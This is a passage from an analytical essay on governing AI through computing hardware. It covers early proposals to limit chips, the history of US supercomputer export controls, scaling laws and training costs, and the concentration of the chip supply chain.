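A limit on hardware prevents AGI only if AGI needs more computing power than people can already assemble. Suppose governments had frozen chip technology in November 2012, when the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Brain emulation would have been out of reach, because even the lowest estimate of the computing power it needed was a hundred times higher. But if AGI needed only the 10¹⁴ operations per second that Moravec attributed to the brain, many supercomputers were already fast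 enough, and the freeze would not have prevented it. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that researchers might design AGI specifically to run efficiently on existing hardware.

AI-risk writers use the term "hardware overhang" to mean that enough computing power to run AGI exists before anyone has written the program. Once someone writes it, the program can immediately run fast or in many copies. Fear of an overhang is a reason to restrict hardware before a surplus builds up, but if the surplus already exists, it is a reason not to bother. In 2012 nobody knew how much computation AGI would take, so nobody could tell whether there was already a surplus. Berglas worried that there was, and his call to destroy existing processors was at least consistent with that worry.

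Branwen's argument avoids this difficulty because it rests on brain emulation, the one proposed route that clearly needed much faster computers. But it offers little to anyone mainly worried about designed AGI. Slower chips would also make designed AGI more likely to come before emulation, which some people would have regretted. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought emulated humans might help to control AGI, and considered emulation the most promising way to enhance human abilities.

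Both proposals were also extremely broad. Berglas's proposal would have weakened every office computer, and Branwen acknowledged that slower progress would raise prices for simple devices and for poor countries. Neither suggested limiting only those who used enormous amounts of computing power. This made sense if a clever program might run on an ordinary machine, because monitoring only the largest users would miss it. But it meant asking everyone in the world to accept worse computers because of a danger most people had never heard of.

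### Export controls on supercomputers

The United States already had a narrower control on hardware, intended to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to develop weapons. Exporters needed a government licence to sell such countries any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated this figure from a machine's design.

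From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, in the first tier, needed no licence, while the rules essentially prohibited sales to countries in the fourth, such as Iran and Iraq. The third tier covered about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and the limit for this tier rose repeatedly. The figures come from *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), two reviews by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress.

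| Date | Speed above which a sale to the third tier needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| Shortly before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| Shortly before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Presidents changed the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising them nearly a thousandfold. Faster chips can explain only part of this, because at the pace of Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip would have grown by a factor of roughly 16 to 40 in eight years. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, and officials set the limits according to what manufacturers expected to sell. In August 2000 the industry predicted that computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, would soon be widely available, so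 the government chose a limit of 28,000. The limit of 190,000 matched a planned server with 32 Intel processors.

The limits had little to do with the weapons that the controls were meant to prevent. Defense Department officials told GAO that the 2002 limit was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98% of the department's own military computing needs.

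Buyers could have got around even a stricter limit by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster and dividing a calculation among them. By May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated at less than 4,000 MTOPS, so no rule aimed at large machines would have covered it. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. India, a third-tier country, already had clusters of its own. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

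Ordinary computers were also catching up with the older limits. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress. In 1996, a Chinese company would have needed a licence to buy the faster ones.

But the record does not show that controls on computers were bound to fail from the start. The 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford University study that concluded governments could no longer control such machines, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this. GAO's testimony from the same month, also titled *Export Controls*, said that third-tier countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The 2002 increase also had a weak basis. The government had named ten companies that it said would soon sell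 the 32-processor server, but when GAO contacted them, only one was making it.

Officials also disagreed about clusters. The State Department said clusters had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. Experts told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and that some calculations cannot be split into parts that run simultaneously. A limit on single machines could still hinder those calculations, but it would probably have done less to hinder AI based on neural networks, whose arithmetic is unusually easy to split.

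The US government also had trouble learning what happened to the computers it did license. American officials were supposed to visit buyers and check that they were using the machines as agreed. In China, the Chinese government decided when these visits could happen, and by early 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding.

By 2006 the United States had replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). MTOPS did not account for how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory, so two machines with similar ratings could perform quite differently. The new measure rated machines more fairly, but buyers could still build clusters from machines that each fell below the limit.

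In its 2000 review, GAO listed twelve ideas for improving or replacing the system, though nobody had studied them thoroughly. One was to attach a device to each exported computer that would report back to the United States. Government experts warned that this would need the buyer's cooperation, that an unsupervised buyer might tamper with the device, and that it could not reveal what the computer was calculating. Another idea was to restrict the switches and cables that join computers into a cluster. But factories around the world already made this equipment and sold it fairly cheaply, so officials thought controlling it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

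## How scaling tied AI capability to very large training runs

In 2012, the year Branwen wrote about chip factories, a neural network called AlexNet won a leading annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its developers had trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards, equipment that would have fit easily in McGinnis's garage. Judging by the best AI of the day, there was good reason to think the field needed clever people more than it needed computing power.

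That changed within about five years. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computation was used to train AlexNet and the best-known systems that followed. The largest of these training runs, for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used more than 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's. The computation used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months on average. It would have grown only sevenfold over the same period at the pace of Moore's law.

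Better chips explain part of the difference, but most of it came from researchers continually finding ways to use more chips at once and employers being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most systems in OpenAI's analysis trained on one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and each additional GPU helped less. Researchers then got past this limit, for example by having a network process a much larger batch of examples before each adjustment of its weights, so that more chips could be used at the same time.

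OpenAI later extended its analysis back to 1959. Up to 2012, the compute used to train well-known learning systems had doubled roughly every two years, in step with Moore's law. The early AI-risk writers were therefore extrapolating sensibly from half a century in which AI researchers used ordinary amounts of computing power. Most of them published just before that pattern ended or just as it was ending.

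The 3.4-month doubling did not last either. *AI and compute* had warned only against being confident that the trend would stop soon, and a critic replied in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that it had stopped almost immediately. Between 2018 and 2021, the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled, whereas the trend would have produced about ten doublings. AlphaGo Zero's training run had been far larger than any other, and language models did not catch up until about 2020. Since then, their growth has been slower than OpenAI's trend but very steady. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts it at a factor of five each year, or one doubling every 5.2 months.

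### Counting a training run

OpenAI counted the arithmetic in two ways. The first was to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, which OpenAI usually assumed was a third for GPUs. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. The second was to multiply the arithmetic the network needs for one example by the number of examples. The two results for AlexNet differed by less than 10%.

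For a large language model the second method reduces to a short rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards from the network's error to find how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight, bringing the total to about six per weight for each token.

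Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about 75 million times the figure for AlexNet.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out some smaller calculations inside the network, and in designs that send each token through only part of the model, N must count only the weights used for each token. It also excludes the experiments that preceded the training run.

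### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they improve a program by building in what people know, which works in the short term. Then computation gets cheaper, and a simpler program that searches more possibilities or learns from more data overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

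Sutton's clearest case is chess. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. This dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to teach programs how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then improved on those methods with less built-in knowledge and more computation. Sutton thought the lesson was bitter because researchers wanted their own understanding to be what made the programs succeed.

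The essay is fairly thin evidence. Sutton chose the fields himself, gave no figures and did not look for cases where extra computation was wasted. He also acknowledged that modern vision networks keep some human knowledge, such as the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Still, his account contradicts the expectation, common among early AI-risk writers, that AGI would require a theory of intelligence. He wrote that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about what minds contain and build only the methods that discover those contents.

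Sutton credited the falling price of computation, but that helps a lone researcher as much as it helps Google, so it does not by itself explain why AI development became concentrated in a few companies. Development became concentrated because spending rose much faster than prices fell. To spend that much, companies needed some reason to believe that a training run a hundred times larger would be worth the money.

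### Scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of data and measured the loss of each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large amount of text that it did not see in training.

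Loss fell as a power law in compute, data and the number of weights, according to the programming podcast CoRecursive, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these cut the loss by the same percentage. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as long as the developer divided the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by 11%, and a thousand times cut it by 29%.

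Yudkowsky had imagined a team buying a thousand times as much supercomputing power and remarked that nobody could calculate what it would gain. Kaplan and colleagues could now calculate part of the answer. The gain is small for the money, as Yudkowsky suspected, but it follows a regular pattern. A company could train a series of cheap models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of an expensive one.

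Their advice on how to spend the compute turned out to be wrong. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five and a half times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, checked this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models. They found that weights and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute buys a model about three times larger trained on about three times as much text. They fitted their results with this formula:

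L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from their experiments as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

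To test the idea they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. Putting both models into the formula gives these figures:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
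| Loss from too few weights | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss, including 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little data. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would not quite have matched Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it takes less computing power to run because it is smaller.

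Capability still depended on compute after the correction, because model size (N) and training data (D) both have to grow, and compute grows with their product. But the correction also showed that the formula's constants depend on how models are built. Developers had followed the 2020 advice for two years and got less from their chips than they could have. The formula doesn't rule out another improvement of that kind, or a much larger one from an untried design.

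### From loss to abilities

These formulas predict a model's loss, which is not what customers buy a model for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss is the measure to track. In his view, a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and the many techniques developers apply to the model mostly harness that intelligence.

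A developer can forecast the loss of its next model quite well and still be surprised by what the model can do, because loss is only loosely linked to any particular skill. For example, a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy on each digit rises to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like no ability followed by a sudden jump. Arithmetic also makes up a tiny part of ordinary text, so this improvement would barely affect the average loss.

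A model's broad ability follows its training compute more closely than its individual skills do. When developers publish too little for a direct count, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When its researchers tested the method on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is modest because the models on its list differ by factors of ten or more. But the method depends on comparing models of similar efficiency, and Epoch AI did not use it on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which rely more on inference compute.

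Recent figures from OpenAI show that loss depends on more than training compute. Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Under Hoffmann's formula, a company that kept the same methods and multiplied its compute by the same factor every year would see smaller improvements each year, so steady scaling cannot account for the change. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought that gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

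### What the frontier costs, and who can pay

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Some newer models may well have taken more, but their developers have not published enough to confirm it.

Higher spending has driven most of this growth. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold each year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Together, these increases would multiply compute by about 5.2 each year, close to the observed fivefold growth, although the figures cover slightly different periods. A developer that kept its budget fixed and relied on better chips would quickly fall behind.

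Developers have also made training runs longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to this. A run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, partly because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, a developer that wants to keep scaling at the same pace will need to add chips even faster.

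In 2018 OpenAI believed the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that by 2027 the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars each, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. That projection counts only the part of the hardware's value that a run uses up, so buying the chips would cost far more. When Epoch AI included staff costs, hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, staff 29–49%, and energy at most 6%.

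Known costs have since risen more slowly than that projection. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, when the most expensive run on record had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have cost about sixty times as much. Secrecy may explain some of the gap, because the chart includes only runs whose costs someone has been able to estimate. But a billion-dollar run by 2027 looks less certain than it did in 2024.

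The cost of the final run also understates what it takes to compete. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its models. Most of the rest paid for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as saying that developers need these experiments to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long run. A newcomer that could afford only one large run would have to get it right the first time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

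Few organisations can spend on this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. It estimates that at the end of 2025 each was using computing capacity equivalent to roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100. OpenAI's capacity had grown about seventeenfold in two years. It also found that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Enough chips therefore exist for another frontier developer, and a company or government with enough money could try to rent or buy them.

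The number of developers at the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4. They came from twelve developers, including Huawei and ByteDance in China, Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many of the estimates are rough, and another 22 models might also have qualified. A threshold that rises with the largest training run gives a smaller group. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that, since 2010, a median of three notable models a year had used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The annual count has grown by about 11% a year, much more slowly than compute itself.

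### Necessary at the frontier, but not sufficient

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that AGI researchers need almost no physical infrastructure, or that adequate computers are everywhere, at least for the most capable systems at a given time. If two developers know the same methods, the one with more compute will get the lower loss. A developer with less compute can keep up only by having much better methods. If competitors' compute grows fivefold a year, a company that stops adding compute for two years needs methods 25 times as efficient as theirs to stay level. An advantage that large is hard to keep secret because researchers change employers and publish papers.

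Using the most training compute does not guarantee the best model. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, and according to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that the other companies had made. A regulator who looked only at FLOP would have ranked Grok 4 well above models that were about as capable.

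In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues expect the compute needed for any given level of ability to keep falling, while the most capable models stay in a few hands as long as scaling keeps improving models. Both trends can occur within one company. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how a small developer matched the loss of a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the compute, then used ten times more compute to train a better one.

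Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a frontier-sized run. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert. DeepMind trained it with less than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A narrow system of similar size, trained to design something harmful, would look much like thousands of harmless ones. New ideas don't always need large runs either. *AI and compute* includes a list of important results that had needed little compute, and OpenAI wrote that massive compute was "certainly not a requirement" for such work.

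Scaling laws also do not rule out Yudkowsky's idea that someone who understood intelligence better could build AGI with far less computation, because Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues measured only one family of neural networks learning to predict text. People learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words Meta used to train Llama, so learning can evidently be much more efficient. A small group that worked out how to achieve this could train its system without the enormous runs that the leading developers still depend on.

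## Why large amounts of compute can be found, withheld and counted

As long as leading developers depend on enormous training runs, they need buildings full of chips, which officials can look for. Few writers on AI policy discussed this before 2018. In March of that year, two months before OpenAI published *AI and compute*, Hwang (2018) observed in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that most accounts of AI's effects on society mentioned hardware only to explain recent progress and included little about who made the chips or where.

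Hwang thought chips deserved attention because their production is more centralised and easier to monitor than that of software or data. He expected companies to keep training the most complex models in a few large facilities, while finished models spread to phones and other devices, where flawed ones would be hard to recall. That gave regulators a reason to put duties on the organisations that create models. He also warned that hardware might not remain a useful point of control. Researchers were seeking methods that learn from a few examples, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have more reason to fund that research.

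Other writers focused on the same hardware for national security reasons. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a CSET brief, wanted the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China, and his argument does not depend on AI being dangerous in itself. Making AI chips requires machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones, so Khan considered what would happen if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States jointly restricted sales to China.

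In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) examined how a developer could prove that it was behaving as it claimed. They suggested that an auditor could compare the compute a company owns with the compute it reports using on a project. A large gap might point to work the company had not disclosed. They also thought cloud companies were a promising place for such checks, because even large AI laboratories rented much of their compute from them. But developers had no standard way of measuring the compute they used, and experts still disagreed about how important compute was to progress in AI.

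In 2024 Sastry and 18 colleagues, including Brundage and Avin, brought these ideas together. They credited Hwang as one of the first to see the significance of compute. Their main addition was a systematic comparison of compute with the other inputs to an AI system, which explains why a regulator would start with the chips.

### The four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from a highly concentrated supply chain. They rate it against the other inputs, and against the finished model, as follows:

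| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons behind most of them are fairly plain.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they take up space and use power. A cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips may need a building as large as several football fields, with heavy cooling equipment. The owner may spend several billion dollars on it and has to apply for permits and a power supply. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts. A trained model is easier to hide because it is a file. The 405 billion weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take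 up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Data and algorithms are just as easy to carry and hide.

Satellite images do not, however, show what the computers inside a data centre are doing, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, most large data centres mainly held general-purpose machines. An owner could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although this would add to the cost and nobody had yet shown that it would work for an AI supercomputer.

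Compute is excludable because whoever physically possesses the chips can disconnect anyone else. A cloud company, for example, can cut off a customer halfway through a training run. An owner who notices hackers using a cluster can lock them out, but can't take back any model weights they have copied. A developer can therefore control who uses a trained model only while it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in questions. It loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Chips are also rivalrous, so a company that uses 30,000 of them for a secret project has to take them away from other work, and its staff or customers may notice.

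Chips are easy to count, and each has a known speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. The other inputs are harder to measure. Two datasets of a trillion tokens can differ greatly in quality, and the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Sastry and colleagues found talent the hardest to quantify. Citation counts, for example, favour older scientists and vary between fields. A government that tried to track researchers as closely as chips would also violate their civil liberties.

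Financial markets have begun to treat compute as measurable. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced compute futures in May 2026. The contracts use a standard unit, one hour of an H100 running on 16-bit numbers, and convert time on other chips into it at fixed rates. A rival exchange announced its own plan in September. Traders would be unlikely to bet on compute if they thought nobody could measure it. But the contracts require only an agreed price for an hour on a chip, while a regulator wants to know how much arithmetic went into a particular model.

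That second quantity is harder to establish. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that developers mix high and low precision within one training run, and that an 8-bit operation takes much less hardware than a 64-bit one, although each counts as one operation. Sastry and colleagues write in their summary that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", but acknowledge in a footnote that measures of training compute were not yet fully standardised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the broader criticism that hardware-based policies assume technical abilities nobody has demonstrated.

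Concentration makes the other three properties more useful. If one company makes nearly all the advanced chips, a government can learn where most of them went from that company's sales records, and it can cut off a buyer by persuading the company not to sell to it. The production of frontier models is also concentrated, as the table shows, but that helps little once copies of the models are in circulation.

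### The size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the size of the largest one known. Nvidia rates the H100 at 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose each does useful work at 40% of that speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

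To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, and an allowance for networking and cooling brings this to about 1.4. The whole cluster then draws

32,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts,

as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Sastry and colleagues, in an estimate of their own, used a 2023 Amazon price of about $5.60 an hour for each H100. At that price the run would cost about $390 million.

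Sastry and colleagues assumed that chips reach 30% of their rated speed, which would raise the requirement to about 43,000 chips and 60 megawatts. A developer could make the same run much less conspicuous by spreading it over a year, which would take only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. But competitors would probably have moved on to better models by the time it finished.

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's main product. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The B300 is a little over twice as fast on 16-bit numbers but also uses more power. The figures for it here are approximate:

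| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed (FLOP per second) | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Useful speed at 40% | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chip-days for 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 14,300 |
| Power per chip, with server and cooling | 1.4 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
| Power for the whole run | 45 megawatts | 29 megawatts |

Switching to the B300 cuts the number of chips a training run needs by more than half but the power by only about a third, so as chips improve, electricity use reveals a run of fixed size for longer than the number of chips does. Frontier runs are also growing. A run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 71,000 B300s and 143 megawatts over 90 days.

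Large clusters have become common. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips are now equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and need over 10 gigawatts. The 32,000 chips in the example are about 0.2% of that total. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus beside a nuclear power station, and describes both as detectable and possible to monitor. A campus of that size could power about twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once on H100s. An outside observer could detect and monitor the buildings, but could not tell how many runs were under way, if any.

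### Who makes and owns the chips

Making a chip starts with a wafer of silicon. A lithography machine projects patterns of light onto it to lay out the circuits. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. In 2019 an EUV machine cost more than $100 million. For the previous generation, known as immersion machines, Khan listed only ASML and Nikon of Japan as suppliers.

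Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. He considered know-how, which engineers acquire only by doing the work, a bigger obstacle than money or blueprints. His decade runs to the end of 2029, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but the Washington think tank ITIF (2025) still described these tools as a significant chokepoint in the near term. Khan also expected that, without advanced foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90-nanometre chips, which are far too old for leading AI. That has not happened so far. Chinese factories had already bought many immersion machines, and the chipmaker SMIC has used them to make much more advanced chips for Huawei, though less efficiently than it could with EUV.

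TSMC does most of the next step, fabrication. In 2020 it had about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. Across all generations of chip, TSMC's share of contract manufacturing rose from 59% in 2016, according to Hwang, to about 70% in 2025. SMIC is the main Chinese alternative.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor to reduce the time it spends waiting for data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has been working to join them.

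Concentration has loosened most clearly in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing capacity shipped by the five main suppliers of AI chips, according to a chart from Voronoi, a data-graphics site. Google supplied about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The two Nvidia figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covers only GPUs, and Google's and Amazon's own chips are not GPUs. Still, Google's chips have helped it build up more AI compute than any other company held at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

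Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all rely on TSMC to make their leading AI chips, so more designers do not necessarily mean more independent sources of chips. A government that could influence TSMC would have influence over the supply of all four companies' chips. Huawei can instead turn to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, so Chinese production matters more to the control of compute than a 3% share suggests. If that production grows, buyers will be able to get AI chips from a supply chain that the United States and its allies do not control.

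Ownership, the last step, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures combine company accounts with analysts' estimates and do not cover every owner. The companies rent out many of their chips, so a regulator who knows who owns a chip may still have to ask who is using it.

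### What scaling added to an industry that was already concentrated

Compute became governable because AI training came to need large amounts of it and because few companies could make good AI chips. These two developments could have happened separately. If hundreds of companies around the world could make such chips, as many can make steel, a frontier training run would still fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts. A government could find such buildings on its own territory, measure what they used and switch them off. But it could not keep chips away from a rival country, which would buy them from another supplier.

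Suppose the chip industry were structured as it is today, but the best AI systems were still trained on two gaming cards, as AlexNet was in 2012. A handful of companies would control the supply of chips, but an AI developer's order would look like a gamer's. To restrict AI, a government would have to restrict computers for everybody, as Berglas proposed.

Scaling produced buyers large enough to notice, while the structure of the chip industry limited the number of sellers. Scaling also made those sellers more important. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders of chips. Manufacturers could not easily catch up, since EUV machines alone had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. A buyer that loses its supplier in such a tight market will struggle to find another.

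Compute also became easier to regulate when chipmakers began to sell specialised products for AI data centres. Developers train frontier models on these products, not on the chips in wristwatches and dishwashers that Yudkowsky had raised as an objection. Sastry and colleagues estimated that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule that covers only these chips can leave almost every computer in the world unaffected.

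### How far chips resemble uranium

Yudkowsky and Berglas both compared computer hardware to nuclear material, and the comparison has since become common in policy writing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest version of it, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and a government can control both physically. The paper adds that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences the power of a bomb. This claim about capability is weaker, since Grok 4 used more training compute than any other known model but was not clearly the best.

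Sastry and colleagues compare chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, rather than to the uranium itself. Enrichment plants turn uranium into fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, into material for bombs. Data centres use chips to turn data into models, which may also be useful or dangerous. They find the nuclear record encouraging because inspectors have kept accounts of nuclear material for decades, relatively few countries have built weapons, and no terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb. North Korea, however, built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59.

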